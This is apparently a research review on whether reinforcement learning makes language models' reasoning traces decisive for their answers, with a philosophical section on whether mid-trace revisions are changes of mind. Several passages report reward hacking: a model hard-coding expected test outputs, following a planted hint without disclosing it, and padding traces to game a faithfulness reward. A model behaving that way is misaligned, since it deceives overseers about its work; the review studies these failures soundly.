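CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On many of these tasks, the model's trace no longer showed any work. On a small sudoku, the model restated the rules, said it would deduce the missing numbers, and ended the trace there. Llama 3.2-3B, which the team trained on the same tasks, wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt, as its trace for a futoshiki puzzle.

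A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace leads another reader to an answer. The researchers remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. SR fell on 17 tasks. The answers can match without being correct, so SR measures how self-contained a trace is, and a trace that clearly explains a wrong answer can score well.

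Yu and colleagues tested whether the model needed its trace by training it again on the same tasks to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the reasoning version scored 5.3 percentage points lower on average than the direct-answer version. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning version scored 18 points higher.

This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it doesn't depend on cutting or altering traces. But it shows only that the traces the model learned to write were useless on those tasks, and better ones might still have helped.

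The scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose when the team trained the same model on the hardest level of MATH problems, with accuracy going from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The MATH result roughly fits the gradient argument's prediction, since competition problems are hard to answer without working through intermediate steps.

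### Solving early and solving late

CIR averages over the whole trace, so it depends on where the model solves the problem as well as on whether it needs the trace. Suppose two traces are each 1,000 tokens long. In both, the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.05 until it has solved the problem and 0.95 afterward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between those two probabilities is about 0.49, using natural logarithms.

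| | Solved at token | Share of cuts before the solution | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves early, then checks | 200 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Explores, then solves late | 800 | 80% | 0.40 |

Without a trace, both answers would have a probability of 0.05, so both depend on the trace equally. Yet the first score is just under 0.1, low enough for Yu and colleagues to infer that the model had effectively decided before it began to reason. CIR would rise to almost 0.49 if training only removed the 800 tokens of checking from the first trace, and it would fall further if training added more checks.

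A simple remedy is to report the divergence between the answer before reasoning and the final answer, which is 0.49 for both traces. This problem probably doesn't explain most of the low scores on ReasoningGym, because many of those traces were short and vague, and the model did as well without them. It would matter much more for a model like R1, which writes long checks after it reaches an answer.

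*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a similar measurement for detecting models that exploit a loophole in the reward. The method, TRACE, cuts the trace at several points, forces an answer at each, and treats a high reward from a small part of the trace as a sign of too little effort. In one example, the problem's ID number gives away the answer, but the trace never mentions it. TRACE detected such cases in mathematics over 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. But an early right answer can also come from an easy question or a quick solution, so the result needs to be compared with how much work the task normally takes.

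### Why the two studies disagree

Model size is one difference. Fu and colleagues got their best results from a 32-billion-parameter model and the full R1, while Yu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Among Yu and colleagues' models, low scores were most common in the smallest, and SR generally improved in the largest. But size can't be the whole explanation, because both teams trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

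The training data probably matter more. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of each puzzle. With that much practice on one narrow task, a model may learn to produce the answer without needing the trace. Fu and colleagues trained on varied mathematics problems and mostly tested the model on other kinds of task, for which it had less chance to learn such a shortcut.

The state of the model before training also matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks with a low CIR before training tended to have a low CIR afterward (a correlation of 0.40). In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning became more influential in the base model but not in the chat model.

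The interventions also differ, since cutting the trace only removes text, while random text gives the model something misleading to read. A fall in accuracy after random text may therefore partly reflect confusion, as with other text the model wouldn't have written. More importantly, the ideal pattern requires resistance to a biased question, which CIR doesn't test. A model can improve on one measure while its score on the other stays the same or falls.

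Finally, six tasks is a small sample, and the results from the larger sample are less negative than they sound, since CIR didn't fall on 21 of the 40 tasks. Yu and colleagues also chose tasks on which the untrained model had intermediate accuracy, so the proportion of tasks on which CIR fell would probably change with a different selection.

On mathematics, the detailed results run against each paper's overall conclusion. Fu and colleagues, who are optimistic about outcome-based training, found that random text had less effect on MATH-500 after training. Yu and colleagues, who are skeptical, found that CIR more than doubled on hard MATH problems. Both results can hold if the trained model needs its working to reach an answer but has become better at recovering from damage to it.

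### Distilled models that change their answers more

In a third comparison, distilled models changed their answers more often than models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) made models answer before the trace and compared that answer with the final one. The questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science, mostly areas where written reasoning helps chat models little. Distilled R1 models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B and 25% for chat models.

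Both this study and Fu and colleagues' included QwQ-32B and the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, so the reversal can be explained by differences in the questions and the measure, but not in the models. In Fu and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B failed only on LogiQA, the task most like those Lewis-Lim and colleagues used. Neither random text nor a biased question significantly affected the model there.

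A model whose first answer is usually right rarely needs to change it. The distilled models were much less certain of their initial answers, and they often corrected an initial mistake. They may have less knowledge, or they may be unusually bad at answering without a trace because nearly all their reasoning examples included one. Either would make them change answers more often. When the two models trained by reinforcement learning changed an answer, they were more likely than chat models to be correcting a mistake.

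Even when QwQ-32B kept its initial answer, its confidence in that answer often changed during the trace. In the distilled models, confidence often jumped near the end of the trace, which would give them a high CIR.

### Better traces or better use of them

Training could make a trace more useful by improving what the model writes or how it uses what it has written. Dalton separated these two effects by exchanging traces between successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: after fine-tuning on examples, after training on preferences between responses, and after outcome-based training. Each version wrote solutions to addition problems, then answered from the solutions the other versions had written.

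Given the same solutions, the three versions of the model were about equally accurate, and all three did better with solutions written by the final version. Outcome-based training had therefore improved the solutions the model wrote, with no sign that it made the model better at using them. But a solution usually ends with its answer, so the other versions may have just copied the answer, which the final version got right more often.

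Only the final version was significantly more accurate with written reasoning than without it, by 6.2 percentage points on problems it completed both ways. But its gain was not significantly larger than that of the version trained only on examples, so this is weak evidence that the last stage made the reasoning more useful.

Dalton also hid parts of a solution from the model's attention while it continued writing. Hiding a line that used a carried digit did no more damage than hiding a random line, probably because the line before it usually stated the same carry. Hiding both lines changed the corresponding digit of the final version's answer more often than hiding a random pair of lines.

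In a separate test with the text held fixed, lines about carries influenced later predictions more in the final version than in the version trained on examples. But this increase had already appeared after preference training, which brought no comparable gain in accuracy. The versions differed less on subtraction. These results don't establish that outcome-based training itself made the carries more decisive.

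### When the prompt contains a shortcut

Outcome-based training can also make a model depend less on its trace. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Gemma3-1B, a small chat model, on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could earn three-quarters of the reward by copying it instead of doing the arithmetic.

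During ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, while its traces seldom mentioned them. The researchers then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace and measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers:

balance = (shift from trace − shift from prompt) / (shift from trace + shift from prompt)

If changing the trace moves the answers by 0.2 and changing the prompt moves them by 0.6, the balance is −0.5. The balance became increasingly negative over training, so the answer came to depend more on the prompt and less on the trace.

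Gemma3-4B learned a similar shortcut when the team trained it to repair computer programs and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. Its pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but leveled off at about 32% on hidden ones. The model often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of repairing the program, and its traces almost never revealed this. Results were similar for a 12-billion-parameter version.

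### Disclosure is a different property

Whether a trace mentions a hint does not show whether the trace determines the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that in small distilled models, traces that never mentioned a hint still raised the model's confidence in the hinted answer step by step. In QwQ-32B, some traces explicitly attributed the answer to the hint, but confidence stayed flat throughout, so the text had little visible effect.

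Studies of disclosure can't settle whether training makes a trace more decisive. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model through 800 steps of outcome-based training. Another model read the traces and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. They scored this judge by multiplying the share of influenced cases it caught by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly identified as uninfluenced, so random guessing would give 0.25.

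Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but it then fell by 0.04. The 0.11 figure uses the best result from those 300 steps, so chance variation probably inflates it. Training on tasks that require following detailed instructions gave a larger early rise of 0.17. Xiong and colleagues say that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) also found an early improvement that didn't last.

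As disclosure rose, attention from the answer to the trace didn't increase and often fell, while attention to the prompt increased. Attention is only indirect evidence, though, and another of the team's tests suggests the opposite. When they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer would change to match, the versions of Qwen3-4B that disclosed hints more also tended to follow the altered conclusion. The relationship was less consistent in the distilled model.

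Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning doesn't materially reduce how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behavior, even at the scale of OpenAI's frontier models. This is reassuring for people who inspect traces, but it doesn't show whether training makes the trace more decisive, because a trace can reveal what a model is doing without determining its answer.

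### Changing the training

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to keep the model's answer dependent on its reasoning. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning, training it to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answer. They did this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero.

| Expert traces | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
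|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. So reasoning could help on these tasks, but the model hadn't learned a useful way to reason on its own. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors a model already has. On one matrix puzzle, a model trained on 64 expert traces wrote out the matrix after each operation, while the original model had only described the operations in general terms.

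The second method adds CIR or SR to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × CIR (or SR)

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at only ten cuts per trace. With a weight of 1, either addition raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as under ordinary training. The gain in SR persisted after they removed paraphrases of the question from the traces, so the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning.

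A model rewarded directly for CIR can raise its score by withholding its answer until the last line, even if the preceding steps don't lead to that answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with the CIR reward was asked how many swaps would make a string of binary digits alternate. It wrote two long lists of apparently arbitrary numbers, then gave 557 as the answer. The reward for correctness discourages such traces only when the answer is wrong, so a high CIR after this training is weaker evidence of useful reasoning than a high CIR without it.

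Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed how the model learns from it. One of their methods blocks attention from the answer to the prompt during weight updates, so the answer has to depend on the trace. Another, called CoT Gradient, runs the model normally but lets only trace positions contribute directly to the weight update. In the arithmetic experiment, both methods kept the balance between trace and prompt near or above zero, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the professor's guess was wrong.

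The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only during testing. The model trained with CoT Gradient was about as accurate as the one trained with the standard method, and it followed the wrong hints about as often. But among responses that followed a hint, the share whose traces reflected it at least implicitly reached about 90% with CoT Gradient and declined with standard training.

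## Whether a mid-trace change of answer is a change of mind

When a model gives reasons for B and then writes "Wait, the answer is C", people naturally say that it changed its mind. Experiments can show whether that sentence changed the final answer. Whether it also expressed a change of mind depends on what a change of mind requires, a question philosophers have studied mostly in relation to people.

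### What changing one's mind requires

Suppose a traveler believes that her train leaves from platform 4. She reads on the departure board that it leaves from platform 6, so she walks to platform 6 and waits there. Her change of mind has four parts:

1. She had an earlier belief.
2. A different belief replaced it.
3. She made the change for a reason, which was what she read on the board.
4. The new belief lasted and guided what she did next.

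No single philosopher proposes exactly this list, but each part draws on an established discussion. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argues that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, distinct from argument or proof, and that it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Logic doesn't determine which ones to remove. If the traveler believes that all coastal trains leave from platform 4 and that hers is a coastal train, her beliefs imply that her train leaves from platform 4. The board contradicts this, but she could restore consistency by giving up either belief.

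A trace resembles an argument more than a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) surveys formal theories in which a belief state is a set of sentences, and a change adds or removes some of them. A model can only add to its trace, so the only sign that it has given up an earlier line is that later steps stop relying on it.

A person may also reason from a supposition, or from a claim she thinks is false, to look for a false consequence (Wright 2012). A mathematician who writes "suppose √2 is a fraction" and later rejects the supposition hasn't changed her mind about √2. Some reversals in mathematical traces are probably of this kind, and a count of abandoned lines of reasoning would include them.

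Harman also holds that people should change their views only for a positive reason, and then as little as possible. Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's later book *Change in View*, lists a related rule, the Get Back Principle, under which people should not give up a belief they can rationally reinstate at once. Suppose a model states an answer, writes "wait", and confirms the same answer two lines later. A reasoner following this principle would have kept the answer during the check, so the text is better described as testing a belief than as abandoning one.

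In a trace, a model often abandons a plan rather than an answer, and people change their minds about plans too. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organize a person's later activity. Plans can do this only if they usually resist reconsideration, because someone with limited time can't reopen a decision every time an alternative comes to mind. One design for artificial agents based on this theory filters out options that conflict with the current plan, unless a separate module flags one as worth considering.

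The plan to convert 66666 to decimal organized the model's reasoning in this way, since the model followed it through to a result. If a model instead drops every approach within a few lines, which is an extreme form of underthinking, there is little evidence that it had an intention that it could change.

### Basing a change on a reason

The requirement that a change be based on a reason is the hardest to test. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) considers a person who recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The order of these thoughts isn't enough to make this an inference, because unrelated thoughts can also follow one another. Causation isn't enough either. In an example Boghossian takes from Alvin Plantinga, seeing Aline makes a man drop his coffee, and he then notices that his shirt is stained. Seeing Aline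 caused his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer the stain from her presence.

The problem arises even when one thought directly causes another. In another of Boghossian's examples, a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, and this immediately makes him think of all the suffering in the world. He hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. According to Boghossian, an inference must satisfy the Taking Condition: the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He adds that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way, so the condition doesn't fully solve the problem.

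If removing a sentence and resampling shifts the distribution of answers, the sentence had a causal effect, but it may not have given the model a reason to change its answer. For example, von Recum and colleagues studied mostly distilled models, which wrote "wait" after unfamiliar text. That "wait" could be decisive simply by prompting a fresh attempt that ends in a new answer, whether or not the old one was wrong.

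It is also hard to say what taking involves. If it requires a belief about how premises relate to conclusions, young children seem to be unable to reason. Boghossian describes a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. The boy thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so he must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, even if the boy has no concept of a premise. Treating the belief about how premises relate to conclusions as another premise doesn't help, because the thinker would then need a further belief connecting the longer list of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end.

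Boghossian finds it more promising to say that a thinker follows a rule of inference. But to follow a rule intentionally, a person has to infer what it requires in the present situation, so explaining inference by rule-following leads to another regress.

Other philosophers require less for inference. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that we can understand inference without the taking condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that transitions guided by rules built into a cognitive system are enough for an implicit form of taking. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, supports an unreflective form of taking and compares inference in humans and other animals. Shea holds that a thinker who infers has some appreciation that the conclusion follows, and that the difficulty is to explain this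 appreciation without an explicit second belief about the first.

The choice between these accounts determines what an experiment on a trace could show. If built-in transitions are enough, researchers can change the content of a model's stated reason and test whether its answer changes accordingly. But Boghossian is concerned with conscious, voluntary reasoning, and no edit to a trace can show that a model reasons that way.

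### Four kinds of revision

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. The right answer is 408, but if it adds 58 instead of 68 to 340, it gets 398. The table shows four invented traces that a search for "wait" or "no" would treat alike.

| Kind of revision | What the model writes | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New answer after a found error | "398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, so 408." | It changed, and the text gives a relevant reason. |
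| New answer without a reason | "398. Wait, 408." | It changed, but the text doesn't explain why. |
| Same answer after "wait" | "408. Wait, let me check. Yes, 408." | It stayed the same. |
| Rejection of a view never held | "Is it 398? No, 408." | The model's internal state favored 408 throughout. |

The evidence for a change of mind is strongest when the model finds an error in its old answer and the new answer follows from the correction. Even then, the model might have switched to 408 without writing the correction, so a causal test is still needed to check whether the correction led to the switch.

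The model may have a reason for changing its answer even when the text doesn't include one. It could have recomputed 17 × 24 internally before writing 408, much as the distilled models in Phan and colleagues' tests silently corrected errors.

The change could also be due to chance. If a model gives 398 a probability of 60% and 408 a probability of 40%, two independent draws will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the probabilities stay the same. Researchers can check this by sampling many answers at both points. A distribution that stays at 60–40 indicates chance, whereas a move to 5–95 indicates that something in the model's state has changed.

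When a model writes "wait" and then repeats its answer, it has reconsidered the answer without changing it. Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the reflections they counted left the answer in place. Such a reflection need not express doubt. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished real doubt from "paper" doubt, and held that phrasing a sentence as a question doesn't make anyone doubt it.

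A check can still change the model's confidence, say from 70% to 95%. Whether that is a change of mind depends on the account of belief. According to Feldman, Harman treats explicit belief as mostly all-or-nothing, because nobody could store a probability for every combination of propositions and evidence. On that view the check doesn't change the model's belief, while on a theory with degrees of belief it changes the belief slightly. The check may be reasonable either way. In their summary of *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues point out that a model trying only to maximize expected accuracy may do well to keep reasoning even when it is confident.

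A trace can also reject a view that the model never held. R1's trace about the term "New World Order" may be an example, since the probe's prediction never moved. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative, but they don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone. They compare a reasoning model with a speaker in the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, who cooperates by being relevant, truthful, brief and clear. Rewarding right answers encourages a model to be relevant and to support its statements, but gives it no particular reason to be brief or to reveal its answer early.

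A steady probe reading doesn't prove that the model never favored another option, because the model may have done so in a form that the probe doesn't detect. A brief rise in the reading also doesn't prove that the model believed an answer, since the probe may only have picked up the next candidate to be mentioned, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles.

### Whether a language model has beliefs to change

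Human writing is full of people changing their minds, and a model trained to continue text could reproduce the pattern without holding either view. A novelist who knows the culprit from the start can still write a detective who suspects the butler for ten chapters. The comparison fits distilled models especially well because they learned to write "wait" by copying traces.

Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, argues more generally that to reason, a creature must be able to ask whether one proposition supports or contradicts another, and let the answer influence what it believes. In his view, a robot that has beliefs but can't consider such questions can't reason.

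Reasoning models do write these questions, though, and the answers can affect what follows. In Du and colleagues' geometry trace, the model's doubt about one point's coordinates led it to find a sign error, which made its final answer much more likely. Unlike a novelist, who doesn't need the detective's deductions to discover the culprit, a model may need its written calculations to reach an answer. Imitation explains why a model writes "wait" better than it explains why a particular correction changes what the model can solve.

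A second view identifies beliefs with dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes narrow dispositionalism, which counts only dispositions to behave or to have other mental states, from wide dispositionalism, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. On the narrow version, a model believes that the answer is B if it tends to choose B, reject the alternatives and draw conclusions that fit B. If these tendencies shift together to C, that is enough for its belief to have changed.

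*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides a way to test part of this by assessing whether a model's different outputs are compatible with one underlying belief state that makes them predictable. Its results suggest that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction, but the paper acknowledges that a skeptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the model believes anything.

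For a dispositionalist, a forced answer comes close to measuring a belief, but a single forced answer is a poor measure. Dalton's addition model usually gave wrong answers when interrupted partway through sums it could do without reasoning. It would be odd to conclude that the model had stopped believing the right answers and would soon believe them again. The brief flips that Datta and colleagues filter out also look less like changes of mind if a belief has to show up consistently across several ways of asking.

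Representationalists think a belief requires an internal state that stands for its content and helps produce the behavior. Their best argument is that two systems could give the same answers for different reasons. One might represent the price of a train ticket and use it to plan a journey, while the other has only memorized a reply to each question about the price. If someone corrected the price, the first system would change all its plans at once, while the second would need a separate correction for every reply.

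Probes are relevant to this view, but reading information from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Steering experiments, such as those in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, provide causal evidence that an internal state affects the answer. They don't necessarily show that this state has all the connections that a belief has.

*AI Wellbeing* examines theories of belief from dispositionalism to representationalism and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents (systems built around a language model) to have beliefs. That such systems can have beliefs doesn't establish that a particular sentence in a trace expresses one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is more cautious. It represents an AI system's beliefs as a causal model of the world, and uses the words "belief" and "knowledge" without claiming that the system has a mind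 or is conscious.

Whether a revision counts as a change of mind depends on which of these views one holds. If only the wording changes, and forced answers and activations stay the same, the change of mind is merely apparent. If the model's answers change across many ways of asking, a narrow dispositionalist would count this as a change of mind. A representationalist would also want to find the internal state that changed and show that it affects the answers.

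### DeepSeek-R1 and the Python question

In one trace that Boppana and colleagues present as genuine reasoning, the text and the activations both show a change. The full DeepSeek-R1 was answering an MMLU question about what the command `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3 when the tuple is ('abcd', 786, 2.23, 'John', 70.2).

In Python 2, this command prints the first item, abcd. In Python 3, `print` is a function that needs parentheses, so the line is a syntax error. Boppana and colleagues report that the probe's top prediction was initially option B, the Python 2 answer, and that its confidence rose to 90% after R1 had considered each option. At step 38, R1's reasoning turned to Python 3 and a difference between the versions. Both the text and the probe's prediction then switched to option C, presumably the one that says the line is an error.

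The evidence that R1 first favored B is fairly good, since the probe assigned B the highest probability from the beginning, and that probability rose as the model examined the options. But the researchers trained this probe to predict the model's final answer, so a reading of 90% for B means that traces with similar activations usually end in B. A dispositionalist might accept this as a rough description of believing B, but a representationalist would need evidence that R1 represented B as true, not only that it was on course to choose B. Forcing R1 to answer just before step 38 would help, but the published discussion of this example relies on the probe.

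The change to C is clearer because the text and the probe's output changed in the same direction at about the same time. If only the text had changed, R1 might have been imitating a correction, and a reader couldn't have known about a change in the probe's output alone. This example doesn't show which changed first, and the timing results across many traces are mixed.

R1 wrote down a relevant reason that supports C. The question had specified Python 3 from the start, so the reason didn't come from new evidence. R1 seems to have started using information it had not yet used, much as a person might reread an exam question and notice a word. That can be a good reason to change an answer.

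What the example lacks is a test of whether R1 chose C because of this reason. Researchers could cut the trace after the model turns to Python 3 and compare several continuations:

- The model's own remark about the difference between the versions.
- A remark of similar length and style, which wrongly states that Python 3 still accepts `print` without parentheses.
- A remark that mentions Python 3 but makes no claim about `print`.

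If R1 usually chooses C after its own remark and B after the false one, its answer depends on what the remark says. If it chooses C after all three, the stated reason wasn't needed for the switch. But R1 might also reject the false remark because it knows Python well, so if it still chooses C, the text after the remark would need a closer look. Macar and colleagues' work also suggests using sentences that R1 could have written at that point, because models may disregard a handwritten one.

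**Persistence.** The switch to C is a correction in both the text and the probe's predictions, so the new answer had at least some stability. A belief should also guide later thought and action. If R1's belief changed, it should add the parentheses when asked, in the same conversation, to repair a Python 3 program containing `print total`. Several follow-up questions like this would test whether R1 had changed its view of Python or only its choice of letter.

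The example provides good evidence that the model had an earlier state and that a new one replaced it. The reason for the change is plausible but untested, and there is limited evidence that the new state persisted. The researchers selected the example as one of two illustrations, so it can show that text and activations sometimes change together, but not how often.

### If another sample had kept the old answer

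Boppana and colleagues sampled R1's responses at a temperature of 0.6, so chance played a part in every trace. If they had restarted this one just before step 38, R1 might have continued without noticing the difference between the Python versions and answered B. One could object that R1 didn't change its mind, since a random draw produced the change.

But a change of mind can depend on luck and still have a good reason. The traveler might have missed the departure board if someone had walked in front of it. Luck affected whether she saw the platform number, but she changed her belief because of what the number was.

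The same distinction applies to samples. Suppose researchers generate 100 continuations from just before step 38, with these invented results:

| | Continuations | Answer C | Share answering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model notes that Python 3 needs parentheses | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Model doesn't note it | 88 | 2 | 2% |

Whether the model writes the remark is random, but once it does, its answer is much less random. If C had been equally common in both rows, the switch would appear random and the remark would appear to have no effect on it. The comparison still can't prove that R1 treats the remark as a reason, because the remark might influence the answer in some other way, so the test with a false remark is also necessary.

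If the model always chose the most probable token, it would make the same revision whenever it started from the same text. That revision could still be an imitation or have no reason behind it, so removing the variation would not settle whether the revision is a change of mind.

Continuations sampled from the same point in a trace can end in different answers, which makes it harder to say whose mind changed. R1's weights stay the same throughout a trace, and if 13 continuations end in C and 87 in B, it makes little sense to say that the weights believe both. The individual run is a better candidate, where a run is the weights together with the text so far and the activations computed from it. Each continuation is then a separate run that shares its earlier text with the others, and 13 of these runs changed their answer.

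This answer has some strange consequences. Researchers can copy a run's text into another model and have that model continue it, as Dalton did with solutions from successive versions of Olmo. The second model may continue as if it had gone through the earlier steps itself. It might be more accurate to say that it received someone else's reasons than that it changed its mind. Similarly, a new conversation with R1 would start without the remark about parentheses, and the model might favor B again.

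A lasting change in the weights takes training, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's formal definition of an "aha moment" comes closer to measuring that kind of change. The definition applies to a problem and a stage of training rather than to a single trace. At every earlier stage, the model must have mostly failed the problem and seldom shifted its reasoning. At the current stage, traces with a shift must succeed more often than traces overall. They found that such events were extremely rare in the small models they trained. Even if the events were common, they would show that a model had learned to solve a problem by shifting strategy, which is different from a run changing its mind about an answer.

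### How people compare

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people often fail, since people don't always know or disclose why they believe something. The Brains Blog's *Rationalization, Belief, and Inference* takes an example from a 2005 study by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen of gender stereotypes in hiring decisions, including one for a police job. As the study's title puts it, people may redefine merit to justify discrimination. An employer could sincerely cite an applicant's experience as the reason for a choice that depended on gender.

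Boghossian's account explains why such a report doesn't settle the matter. He argues that a reason must have played a part when the person formed the belief, and nothing the person says later can make that true. He therefore rejects the proposal that someone's reasons for a belief are whatever they would cite if asked. The report can be wrong, though it may be very good evidence.

The same is true of an explanation that a model gives after its answer. A reason written in the trace, by contrast, comes before the final answer and can affect it. R1's remark about Python 3 could therefore have caused its switch, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. In Macar and colleagues' résumé experiment, for instance, the traces gave professional reasons that varied with the applicant's name, a result similar to that of the hiring study.

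A mid-trace change of answer can also be compared to human insight. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cite the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, whose chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach bananas. Psychologists describe such insight as a sudden restructuring of the problem, in which the animal comes to use boxes that were there all along in a new way. The Python trace has a similar form, since R1 already had the information that it later treated as decisive. But this similarity is weak evidence that R1 had an insight, because a model can learn the written form of an insight from examples.

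Researchers can test a model's reasons more directly than a person's. They can return to the same point in a trace, change one remark and generate a hundred continuations. Psychologists can't rerun an employer's decision with only the applicant's gender changed, so they compare groups of people. This can show that gender affected decisions on average, but not the reason for any particular decision.

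People and models also differ in what they retain. Harman argues that people usually can't remember why they first formed a belief and shouldn't try to, since keeping track of every justification would clutter their minds. He concludes that they may keep a belief unless they come to think their reasons for it were bad. Feldman objects that a belief still needs some current support, such as good reason to trust one's memory on the topic. The traveler may remember next week that her train leaves from platform 6 without remembering the board. R1's stated reasons stay in its context for as long as the trace lasts, but neither the reasons nor the new answer will be available in its next conversation unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.
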